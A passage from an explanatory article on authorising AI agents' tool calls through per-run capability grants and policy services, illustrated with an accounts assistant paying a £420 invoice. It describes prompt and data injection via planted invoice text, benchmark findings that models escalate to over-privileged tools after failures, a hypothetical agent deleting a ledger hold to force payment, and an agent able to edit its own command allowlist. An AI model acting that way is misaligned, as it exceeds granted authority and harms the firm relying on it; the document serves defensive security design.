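# Capability grants and policy services for AI agents: authorising each run and separating simulated from real actions

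## Why an agent's standing permissions are a problem

An AI agent is a language model joined to programs it can call, such as a mail reader, a database or a payment service. The model chooses the program and the values to pass to it, and the software around the model makes the call. Many agents use permissions that somebody granted at installation and that stay the same for every task. Capability-based authorisation replaces these with a capability grant, an unforgeable, expiring permission for named actions on named resources, issued for one run or even one call. A policy service, a program outside the model, returns a decision on each call the model proposes: allow, deny or ask for approval. The run's permission also specifies its execution mode, which is whether its calls go to simulated or real systems. Some evaluations in 2026 failed to keep the two separate.

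Computer scientists worked out most of the ideas behind this in the 1960s and 1970s for machines that many people shared, and AI agents are now a reason to revisit them.

### What happens in a run

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the final result. The running example here is a small firm's accounts assistant. A member of staff asks it to pay one £420 invoice from a regular supplier. The assistant has tools to read mail, read invoices, send money and delete records. During setup, the firm gave it a login for the mailbox, a key to the bank's payment service and write access to the accounts database, because its work requires each of them at some point.

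Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe the following loop. A program assembles a context from the developer's instructions and list of tools, the user's request, and every earlier tool call with its result. From this context, the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here the first call would request the invoice. The program fetches it, adds its text to the context and runs the model again. The next call names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the amount. The program sends the payment and adds the bank's confirmation to the context, and the model reports that it has paid the bill.

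The model only produces text, and another program, which holds the key to the bank account, acts on that text. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. So every call requires two decisions: whether it is a sensible next step, and whether this run is entitled to make it.

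An agent with standing credentials is treated as authorised to do whatever it can do. The model names the payment tool, the program attaches the key, and the bank pays because the key is valid. Nobody checks whether a request to settle a £420 invoice covers this particular payment. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do. They add that there are usually several ways to reach a goal, and permission for one need not cover another.

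Standing authority means the permissions an agent always holds, whatever its task. Security texts call this ambient authority because a program has it merely by running in a particular environment. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cloud-hosted agent may inherit from its environment keys and tokens, the right to execute commands, access to internal network services and the ability to change shared databases. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the design of current agents, which by default can call any tool at any time. An assistant asked to pay £420 can therefore also send £42,000, pay a stranger or empty the ledger.

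### Three ways the invoice goes wrong

The simplest failure is an accidental payment error. If the payment tool expects pounds and the model supplies pence, a £420 payment becomes £42,000. Or the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, so the model receives an error and pays again. Zhou and Zhang mention such retries, which can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Human clerks make these mistakes too, but many firms cap what a clerk can pay without a second signature, while the assistant's bank key has no cap unless someone sets one.

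The invoice can also cause trouble through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. Someone could likewise hide a line in the invoice telling the assistant to pay a different account. That person needs no access to the firm's bank, because the assistant already has it.

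An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which the attacker supplies false information and the agent acts on it while trying to be helpful. For example, an invoice could show the supplier's name with somebody else's account number. A filter looking for suspicious commands would find none, because the user did ask for the invoice to be paid and the account number is in its usual place.

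In the remaining case, nobody attacks the firm and the model reads the invoice correctly, but the payment fails because an old ledger entry has put the supplier on hold. The model has a tool that deletes records, so it deletes the entry and pays the supplier. This completes the task in a way the member of staff would never have agreed to.

There is decent evidence that models use more powerful tools than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Any of the six can do the task alone, but three are ordinary and three have more power than the task needs. The researchers made the ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, then counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of eleven models did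 so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool at the outset in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The errors were staged and the tools simulated, so these figures don't show how often agents in real firms would do the same. But brief service outages are common, and they were enough to shift the choice. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that also involves no attackers, found that when a low-privilege tool lacks some optional feature, models use that as a reason to choose a more powerful tool that has it.

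### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The remedy for all of these cases is the principle of least privilege, which goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Suppose the assistant's run could make only one payment, of £420, to the account the firm already has on file for the supplier. The £42,000 payment, the duplicate, the transfer to a stranger and the deletion would all fail because the run had no permission for them, and nobody would have to work out whether the model had made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. The account must come from the firm's own records, because a permission copied from a forged invoice would authorise whatever account the forger had printed on it. Least privilege would not stop the assistant from paying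 a £420 bill that the firm did not owe.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also describes two ways of recording who may do what. An access control list belongs to an object and names the principals (people or programs) that may use it. A capability is an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object named on it. With a list, the accounts assistant has the same rights whether it is paying a bill or looking for a lost email, because it is the same principal in both runs. With capabilities, its rights can differ from one run to the next.

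Capabilities came out of work at MIT in the mid-1960s on computers that ran programs for many users at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a region of memory, and stated whether the computation could read, write to or execute it. The computation could reach only the objects on its list, which could grow or shrink while it ran.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the case for tickets over lists most clearly, with a story Hardy calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics. To let the compiler write its statistics file, staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a customer named the billing file.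 The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more later. It could refuse the whole directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's for writing the debugging output and the company's for writing the statistics, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two. With capabilities, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The capability both identifies the file and permits writing to it, so a customer without a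 capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

The accounts assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The invoice supplies a name (an account number), the firm's bank key supplies the authority, and the payment joins them. The compiler's programmers knew which line wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right ticket to each. The assistant's case is worse because a language model has no such lines, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". If a run holds one ticket for paying the supplier and another for paying anybody, a planted instruction can still make the model use the wrong one. An agent's authority therefore has to come in separate tickets, and the run must not be able to reach the ones it doesn't need.

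Attacks on real products give some evidence that standing permissions are a problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines eleven attacks on agents and lists excess privilege among the causes of six. One coding agent, Devin, had a tool for putting test servers online, and nothing limited which servers it could expose, so Devin could publish its entire file system. The eleven cases were chosen to illustrate security principles, so they don't show how common excess privilege is.

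### Why an instruction is not enforcement

Developers can instruct an agent to pay only the invoice the user names and never to delete records. Such instructions help but do not settle the matter. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. In some conditions they told the model to use the least powerful tool that would do and to retry before escalating. In others they labelled each tool with its level of privilege, from 1 to 10, and in one they did both. Labels alone cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models they mainly delayed it until the ordinary tools had each failed once. With the instruction added, seven of the eight models completed more scenarios without using a powerful tool, and the largest gain was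 from 18.8% to 51.1%.

That is a real improvement from a few sentences, but in almost half the scenarios the most improved model still either used a tool it didn't need or did not finish. Nothing in the experiment blocked a call, and Parkinson and colleagues present the labels as a complement to enforcement rather than a substitute.

The deeper difficulty is that the model reads its instructions and the invoice as a single text. Databases had a similar weakness, where text typed into a web form could run as a command, until engineers gave them a fixed way to tell commands from data. David C argues that language models offer no basis for a similar fix, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can lower the odds of a successful injection by marking the untrusted parts or training the model to give them less weight, but he doubts that anyone will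 bring the odds to zero.

A low error rate gives a payment system limited protection against attackers. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. That would be respectable against accidents, but an attacker can keep searching for the remaining 1%, and one success may be enough. Models will probably get better at refusing such requests, and the gap between Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much room there is for improvement. The firm still could not know beforehand which invoice the model would get wrong. A payment tool that rejects every amount except £420 does not depend on how the model reads the invoice.

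The check also has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. Amp, a coding agent that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, had permission to edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without asking.

### Why older access control fits badly

Least privilege has been the accepted ideal for fifty years, and existing systems provide it for programs whose purpose somebody knew in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. A developer writes an app to do a fixed set of things and chooses permissions to match. The user sees those permissions at installation, and anyone who doubts the choice can examine the code. An agent has no developer who knows each task in advance. The company that built the accounts assistant did not know that the assistant would have to pay one supplier £420 on a given afternoon, and there is no finished program that someone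 could examine to work out which permissions the task requires.

The user knows the task but is seldom a security expert. Kim and colleagues assume in their design that the user wants the work done but may not know whether a given tool call is safe. Users also state goals rather than operations. For example, "Pay the invoice" doesn't specify whether the assistant may search the mailbox for the invoice, or how far back.

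Organisations have usually granted permissions by role. Everyone in accounts receives the whole department's permissions, far more than any one task needs, because no administrator could reissue a person's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this limit doesn't apply to agents. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions when somebody assigns the work, and could issue them as a signed token that expires, like the one in *AgentCap* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity.

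Permissions fitted to each task are hard to compute. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how a broad grant helps the agent finish but leaves spare authority that an injected instruction can use, while an estimate of what a task needs can be too broad or too narrow. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. But the context now contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written, and software that derives the new permissions from that context could follow the stranger's instructions. Wiping the context first would be safe,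 but the agent would lose everything it had learned so far.

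## What a capability grant contains, and how it is passed on and withdrawn

A capability grant records what a firm has decided a run needs, in a form that a program can check instantly. It names the agent that may use it, the action and resource it covers, any further conditions and when it expires. The issuer signs it with a secret key, so nobody else can write or alter a grant. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, surveys the main formats. It reports that most share these fields, and that many also record the person the agent is acting for and any earlier hand-overs.

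A role, by contrast, belongs to an identity and carries over from one run to the next. The same is true of an API key, a secret string that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. The key usually allows everything its account can do, for as long as the key exists, and anyone who copies it can use it. Zagidulin and Caballero describe people pasting tokens of this kind into an agent's prompt. The firm then cannot tell from the logs whether the agent or the person took an action, and it cannot cut off the agent without cutting off the person too.

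An allowlist entry is a line in a policy, such as "transfers to this account are acceptable". It applies to every run under that policy and does not expire after one use, and an agent cannot pass it to another agent. A grant may still depend on an allowlist, for instance when a firm's list of supplier accounts determines which payees the grant can cover.

A signed grant is protected against forgery but can still be stolen. If the grant is a bearer token, anyone who presents it can use it, and Zagidulin and Caballero warn that tokens tend to end up in logs and in the text a model reads. They recommend tying each token to a second secret key, which the presenter must prove it holds, and keeping that key in a program outside the agent. Then, if a planted instruction got the model to print its token, the attacker could not use the token without the key.

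### AgentCap's token, field by field

*AgentCap* describes a research system that issues a separate token for each tool call. The call goes first to a policy engine, which issues a token or refuses. A gateway then checks the token and forwards the call to the tool. The table shows the token's thirteen fields for the £420 invoice, with invented names and times.

| Field | What it holds | Value for the invoice |
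|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique label | 7301 |
| Agent | The only agent that may present the token | accounts-assistant |
| Action | The kind of operation | write |
| Resource | What the operation acts on | bank_account/transfers |
| Declared intent | The purpose the model gave for the call | pay_bill |
| Session | The run to which the token belongs | invoice-run-12 |
| Trust score | The agent's score when the engine issued the token | 0.8 |
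| Issue time | Start of validity | 14:00:00 |
| Expiry | End of validity | 14:00:30 |
| Call budget | Number of calls allowed at the outset | 1 |
| Prerequisites | Permissions the agent must already hold | get_balance |
| Exclusion groups | Groups that the policy may forbid an agent to combine | financial_write |
| Audit reference | The log entry for the decision to issue | entry 88412 |

Because the engine signs these fields, the gateway can confirm them without contacting the engine. But the token states only the starting budget, so the gateway has to look up how many calls remain. It also has to check whether anyone has revoked the token. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median time was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 microseconds to verify one, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to produce the call.

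The intent field offers limited protection because the model fills it in. A model following a planted instruction can falsely enter "pay_bill". The field still limits a token to one of the purposes the policy allows for that tool, and investigators can compare the stated purpose with what the agent did.

Prerequisites and exclusion groups can also contradict each other. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, the program found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold a permission that another rule forbade it to combine with deletion. That mistake only blocked work, but the program also checks for policies that permit too much, such as one that lets an agent have access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time.

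The table has no row for the amount or the payee. A transfer of £42,000 to a stranger is also a write to bank_account/transfers, so the token doesn't distinguish it from the payment the member of staff asked for. In AgentCap, the engine uses the policy to distinguish them before it issues the token.

### The grant for the £420 invoice

The policy has one block for each tool. AgentCap calls each block a grant, although the run receives the token, not the block. The table shows the published block for sending money, adapted to the invoice.

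| Condition | Setting for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Operation allowed | Write to the firm's bank transfers |
| Purpose the model may declare | Paying a bill |
| Lowest trust score accepted | 0.8 |
| Permission the agent must already hold | Reading the account balance |
| Lifetime of the token | 30 seconds |
| Number of calls | One |
| Exclusion group | Financial writes |
| Argument that needs a trusted source | The payee |
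| Largest amount | £420 |

If the confirmation is lost and the assistant sees an error and tries to pay again, it will need a new token, because the first has a 30-second lifetime and a budget of one call. This prevents a second payment only if the engine refuses to issue another token for the same invoice, and nothing in the block requires it to refuse. AgentCap calls the payee a bound argument, meaning it must come from a source the firm trusts, such as its supplier records, rather than from the invoice alone.

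The last row is an addition, because AgentCap's policy language cannot limit an amount. Its published block would let the assistant send the right supplier £42,000. Other formats can set such a limit. KYA-OS, an agent specification from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, defines a condition called MaxAmount, which sets a ceiling in a named currency. *Governed Action Protocol (GAP)* (Shovan, 2026), a single-author draft, lets a grant constrain the arguments of a call and cap their running total over a period.

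Checking the payee before issue and then leaving it out of the token creates another weakness. The engine approves one particular payment, but the gateway checks only the action and the resource against the token. AgentCap assumes that nobody can tamper with the program that carries the call from the engine to the gateway. If that holds, the payee cannot change on the way. *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock from the network and security company Cloudflare, removes the need for this assumption. The program that prepares a call freezes the whole request, including the recipient and any argument that affects its scope. The engine authorises the frozen request, and the program executes it unchanged.

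### Passing a grant to another agent

Suppose the assistant leaves the transfer itself to a second agent that handles the firm's bank payments. Giving that agent the bank key would bring back standing authority. The assistant should instead pass on its own permission, in a form that can be narrower than the original but never wider. This is attenuation, and *AgentCap* defines it with five conditions:

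a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

The unprimed letters refer to the assistant's token and the primed letters to the new one. The action a and the resource r must stay the same. Neither the budget b nor the expiry e may increase. The depth d, the number of further hand-overs allowed, must decrease.

| | Assistant's token | Valid hand-over | Invalid hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | write | write | write |
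| Resource | bank_account/transfers | bank_account/transfers | bank_account/transfers |
| Budget | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expiry | 14:00:30 | 14:00:20 | 14:05:00 |
| Further hand-overs | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The invalid version breaks three conditions, and breaking any one of them would make it invalid. The valid version also needs a policy rule that lets this type of agent delegate to that one. The assistant signs the new token, and the payments agent presents it with its call. The gateway then checks each token's signature, its limits and whether it has been revoked, working back from the newest token to the one that the policy engine issued. Revoking the assistant's token therefore also disables the payments agent's.

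The depth has to fall with each hand-over because the other four conditions allow everything else to stay the same. Without this rule, two programs could pass the same permission back and forth thousands of times in 30 seconds. The gateway would have to check the entire chain before letting one payment through, and anyone investigating the payment later would have to read it. Depth is a whole number that cannot go below zero, so a token with a depth of two can start a chain of at most two more hand-overs.

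These rules forbid widening a permission but allow little narrowing. If the assistant holds permission for all transfers, it can give the payments agent less time or fewer calls, but it cannot restrict that agent to one supplier. zCaps, a format in which each permission is a signed document, allows such a restriction when the resource has a web address, because the delegator can extend the address, for example from all transfers to a single one. The condition b′ ≤ b also does not stop the assistant and the payments agent from making one payment each. Preventing that requires a counter shared by both tokens.

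Zagidulin and Caballero argue against forbidding agents to delegate. An agent under such a rule can still make a call on another agent's behalf or share its key, and then nobody can tell from the logs who was behind the call. AgentCap ties each token to an agent and a session, which prevents simple copying, but the payments agent can still make a transfer because another agent asked it to. A limit on delegation depth keeps chains short but gives the firm little control over who influences a payment.

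AAuth, a draft protocol for agents by one of OAuth's co-authors, deliberately drops the rule against widening when one independent agent calls another. Instead, a server that represents the user assesses each call against the task as a whole, which the draft describes as more flexible than requiring each agent's permissions to be a subset of the previous agent's. This could help when an assistant checking an expense claim needs to ask a personnel agent whether the claimant still works at the firm, because the personnel agent has to read files that the assistant must not see. Paying one invoice does not need this flexibility, though, and it has drawbacks. The user's server has to be online for every hand-over, and the firm has to trust that server's assessment, whereas AgentCap's five comparisons would give a definite answer.

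### What the existing standards can express

AgentCap's token is its own invention, and no bank accepts it. A firm would prefer a format that other services already support.

Macaroons are the simplest to narrow. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them as a replacement for web cookies that people could share safely. They rely on a keyed hash (HMAC), a short code that only someone with the key can compute and that does not reveal the key. The bank has a root key K and computes the following, where a caveat is a condition on use:

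t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "amount at most £420")
t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "expires 14:00:30")

The bank gives the firm the identifier and t₀. The firm adds the first caveat, computes t₁ and passes t₁ to the assistant without t₀. The assistant can add the expiry in the same way, without contacting the bank. It cannot remove the £420 limit, because it would need t₀ and cannot compute t₀ from t₁. When the bank receives the macaroon, it recomputes the chain from K and checks each caveat.

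A macaroon can therefore carry any condition the bank can check, including the amount and the payee. But the chain does not show who added which caveat, and only a service with the root key can verify it. A macaroon also cannot track how many times it has been used, so the bank must keep a record to enforce a limit of one payment. Madden (2024) raises the practical concern that macaroons have no standard, and he calls the most widely used library for them quirky and not widely liked.

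Most firms already use OAuth, a protocol that lets a person allow one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues an access token with scopes, which are short labels such as "payments:write". OAuth Token Exchange lets a program exchange its token for one that has a narrower scope or works only at a particular service. The new token can name the agent now acting and, nested inside that entry, the agents that acted before it.

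Silverlock notes that the server's own policy determines what the exchange returns. An agent cannot narrow its token itself, so every hand-over must go through the server. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, the standard does not require that revoking one token in a chain also disable the tokens derived from it. The label "payments:write" also cannot specify an amount, such as £420.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, fill that last gap by replacing the label with a structured request, in which a bank can define fields for the amount, the currency and the payee's account. This extension comes closer to the invoice grant than any other OAuth standard. But each service defines its own fields, so there is no general rule for deciding which of two requests is narrower, and a chain of agents still depends on the server to stop an agent from passing on broader permissions than it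 received. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest that a server could use these fields for conditions like a macaroon's caveats, but they know of none that does.

OAuth's protection against theft does not cover the amount either. An extension called DPoP makes the caller prove that it holds a key, but Silverlock points out that the proof covers a request's web address and method, not its contents. Requests to a typical payment service carry the amount and payee in their contents.

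*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), the other OAuth-based proposal, is mainly a way to record responsibility. An Amazon engineer wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. A transaction token accompanies a request through a company's internal services. In the draft, one field of the token names the person for whom the request began, another names the agent that began it, and neither can change afterwards. A third field describes the agent's current context. When one agent hands over to another, a central service replaces the token and updates the third field. Because the field naming the agent stays fixed, Raut's April version added a separate list of actors to name the second agent.

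Such a token would help the firm find out afterwards that the payments agent had acted for the assistant, which had acted for a member of staff. The token would limit the payment only if its context field contained the amount and a service enforced that limit. IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), another draft, describes the lack of a single interoperable way to express who acted for whom as a long-standing gap that agents have exposed.

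No format in Zagidulin and Caballero's survey met all their requirements. Only zCaps and UCANs, a related format, fully met those for narrowing, chaining, revocation, use across organisations and resistance to confused deputies. Agents can extend chains in either format without contacting a server. Neither has an agreed vocabulary for conditions. zCaps reserve a field for conditions that nobody uses, and UCANs specify how to write a condition but have no standard set of terms. Zagidulin and Caballero recommend combining formats rather than inventing another, with a signed chain to carry the permission and an established policy language to express its conditions. For the invoice, the zCap's conditions field would hold the £420 limit, written in terms the bank had published.

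All these formats work best when an agent acts for one person at a time. Silverlock describes an agent that serves a whole team, where Alice may see the revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's access and Bob then asks about it, the agent cannot tell from any current token which sentences came from figures Bob may not see. Silverlock does not think anyone can yet solve this end to end. A firm can give each person a separate run, or limit the shared agent to what everyone may see, which makes the agent less useful.

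### Withdrawing a grant

Expiry is the most dependable way to end a grant because it doesn't require a message to arrive. After 30 seconds the token stops working, even if the network is down and nobody has noticed a problem. Choosing the lifetime is difficult. Zagidulin and Caballero report that AAuth's examples use an hour for the token that grants access to a resource, and an agent can make many payments in that time. A token that lasted only a few seconds would expire before a slow bank responded. The £420 grant therefore also has a budget of one call, which limits the damage an agent can do before the token expires.

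Revocation ends a grant early, but the service that checks the grant must be told about it. Zagidulin and Caballero found no format that avoids this. Many OAuth services check a token's signature locally, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. KYA-OS treats a token as revoked whenever the checker cannot reach the list of revocations. This caution is right for a payment, but it lets anyone who can take the list offline stop the firm's agents from working.

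The formats also differ on who may revoke a grant. With zCaps, anyone in the chain can revoke it, including the current holder, and every grant further down the chain stops working too. KYA-OS lets only the issuer and those above it revoke a grant, on the principle that revocation needs authority from above. The zCaps rule seems better suited to agents, because if the payments agent's software detects that somebody has stolen its key, it should be able to cancel its own permission at once.

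Cloudflare's model goes further and withdraws permissions because of what a run has read, even if nothing has gone wrong. Silverlock proposes that each run start with a ceiling on its permissions, set by the overlap between an approved template for the task and the authority of the person and agent service behind the run. The run's credential expires when the task ends or earlier. Two separate points enforce the limits, one in the software that makes tool calls and one in the network, so that if one has a fault, the other still works. Reviewers can use a log of the decisions to adjust the template for future runs, but never for the current one.

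Within a run, permissions can only shrink, a rule Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. The policy lists in advance which events reduce permissions and which permissions each event removes. When the agent requests protected data, the software withholds the response from the model until every enforcement point has switched to the tighter rules and confirmed the switch.

Silverlock's example resembles the accounts assistant. A nightly agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It also has permission to open support cases with the processor. Once the report arrives, the ratchet removes the agent's access to the processor and to support, leaving only the two ledgers and the summary. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the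 software blocks the call, which would have been allowed a minute earlier. The summary has a fixed format with no free text, so the account history cannot leave that way either.

Nobody, not even a human approver, can restore lost permissions during a run. Work that needs them has to start as a new task, and if that task receives protected data, the same restrictions apply from the start. Runs that do nothing wrong also lose permissions, and Silverlock expects a coarse policy to block much harmless work. The design also cannot stop a leak through a destination that the policy still allows. It is a reference architecture with a worked example, and nobody has measured how much ordinary work it would block.

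### AgentCap's trust score and honest mistakes

AgentCap withdraws permissions for bad behaviour. Every agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. The default rules are:

after a normal outcome, t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)
after an anomaly, t′ = 0.7t

Three anomalies in a row take the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, the agent loses its write permissions. After the third, the score is below 0.3, so the engine revokes everything and sandboxes the agent, so it can't obtain any more tokens.

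Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome closes one hundredth of the gap between the score and 1. One anomaly lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.56, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.44. The agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8, because 79 is the smallest n for which 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.2.

The published block for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, which is the score an agent starts with. A single anomaly would therefore stop a new agent from making any payment, including the invoice, until it had completed 79 normal calls. Even an agent whose long clean record had earned it a perfect score of 1 would drop to 0.7 after one anomaly, and would need 41 normal calls to return to 0.8.

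An honest agent can easily cause an anomaly, because the system counts every refusal as one. Suppose the assistant asks to pay before it has obtained permission to read the account balance, which the block requires. The engine refuses, and the score falls to 0.56. The assistant then reads the balance and asks again, now in the right order, but the engine refuses because the score is below 0.8, and that refusal counts as another anomaly. One more attempt takes the score below 0.3, and the assistant is sandboxed with the invoice still unpaid. The system returns the reason for each refusal, so a capable model might stop after the first. But software commonly retries a few times, and *AgentCap* describes no procedure for releasing an agent from the sandbox.

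The score also belongs to the agent rather than the run. Unless the firm resets it, a mistake on Monday's invoice can block Tuesday's, which seems inconsistent with a design meant to give each run only the permissions for its own task.

The severity is justified because the engine cannot distinguish an agent that sends a wrong request by accident from one that is testing the policy for gaps on an attacker's behalf. If scores recovered quickly, an attacker could hide each probe among a few harmless calls. The paper reports a test of 23 combinations of settings, in which it took between one and ten anomalies to sandbox an agent, and a legitimate request included in each trial always went through. The trials did not measure how soon an honest agent could get back to work.

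The tests point to a milder setting. Raising the recovery rate from 0.01 to 0.05 still led to a sandbox after three anomalies, and it would cut the 79 normal outcomes to 16. A firm could also lower the score required for payments, so that one refusal did not block them. AgentCap applies the same rate of decay to a request made in the wrong order and an attempt to pay an unknown account. Separating the two would be better still, since only the second suggests an attack.

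### Permission for a tool and permission for this use

A more basic objection is that permission to use a tool does not authorise every use of it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three software packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can reach, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A payment therefore goes ahead if the payment tool is available and the account number has the right format.

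To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call down two paths. The call would have changed a merchant's payout account to one the merchant did not own. LangChain's standard path made the change, on a simulated payment system. On the other path, a control called ScopeGate refused because the account was not on the merchant's verified list. The call was written in advance to stand in for a misled model's output, so the demonstration shows how the software handles a bad call, not how often models produce one. The complaint is that developers have to add such checks themselves.

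One reply is that a capability in Hardy's sense avoids this problem because it names the object as well as the permission, so a ticket for paying the supplier can't be used to pay anyone else. Zagidulin and Caballero accept this, but add that the protection is only as precise as the name. AgentCap's token names bank_account/transfers, which covers every transfer the firm could make, so the token alone doesn't prevent the problem. The firm is protected by a check on the payee before the engine issues the token, but any argument that the policy's author forgets to bind is not checked.

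Mellafe Zuvic's own response is to check the values in every call. ScopeGate checks that the policy covers the tool, that restricted values such as the account are on their allowed lists, that the amount is within a ceiling, and that the call has an identifier that exposes accidental repeats. It refuses any call that fails a check. This works only if the model cannot influence the lists and ceilings. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or during drafting, and that nothing change the policy during a conversation.

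That condition is hard to reconcile with a separate grant for each run. A list the firm fixes in advance has to include all its suppliers, so ScopeGate would let the assistant pay £420 to the wrong one. Narrowing the list to the supplier on this invoice requires interpreting the staff member's request. The condition holds if a person picks the supplier from a menu. If a language model reads the request and fills in the name, the firm still gets a narrower grant, but part of its policy now comes from a model.

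## How a task is turned into a grant

The £420 grant was easy to write because the request named one invoice and the firm already had the supplier's account on file. Suppose the member of staff instead says, "Pay the invoices in this folder," and the folder contains a dozen documents that arrived by email. The request specifies the action and the folder, but the payees, the amounts and the number of payments appear only in the documents, some of which may be forged.

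A grant is incomplete if it omits a call that the task needs, so the agent has to stop or ask. It is loose if it permits calls that the task doesn't need, which leaves room for mistakes and attacks. Nobody can write a grant for the folder task that is both complete and tight before opening the folder. Suppose the folder holds either a £420 invoice from a printer or a £900 invoice from a caterer. The request is the same in both cases, so a grant written beforehand has to be the same too. A grant that covers both payments is loose, because only one is needed. A grant that covers only the printer is incomplete if the folder holds the caterer's invoice.

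The writer could replace the values with a rule, such as "pay the account shown on each invoice". This rule fits both folders exactly, but it lets anyone who forges an invoice choose which account is paid.

An administrator can write the grant in advance, a language model can write it from the request, a trained classifier can predict it, or a program can compute it from the permissions an application already defines. All four methods have difficulty with the folder, but at different points.

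### Rules written in advance

An administrator goes through the agent's tools, writes rules allowing the calls and values its work will require, has a colleague review them and installs them for every run. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, a system in which developers write the rules by hand or review a program's drafts while they build the software. The rules vary with what the user is trying to do in each application. When a call fails the check, CSAgent asks the user or gives the agent guidance on how to continue.

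A hostile invoice can't influence rules written before it arrives, but the people who write those rules have to foresee every task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested two fixed policies on 20 office tasks. One blocked every change to files and mail, and the agent finished none of the tasks. With the other, which blocked only deletion, the agent finished almost as many tasks as it did with no policy, but nothing stopped it from forwarding sensitive emails when the user hadn't asked it to.

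For the folder, an administrator could limit payments to suppliers in the firm's records and cap each one. The account number would come from those records, so a forged invoice in a known supplier's name would at worst send money to that supplier. Like ScopeGate's fixed list, these rules would still let the agent pay the wrong supplier, and they would also block a genuine new one. Such rules work better as an outer limit than as the grant for a run. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system for controlling agents' tool calls, uses hand-written rules this way. Its generic policies take effect before the task's policy, which cannot allow a call that a generic policy forbids.

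### Grants written by a model

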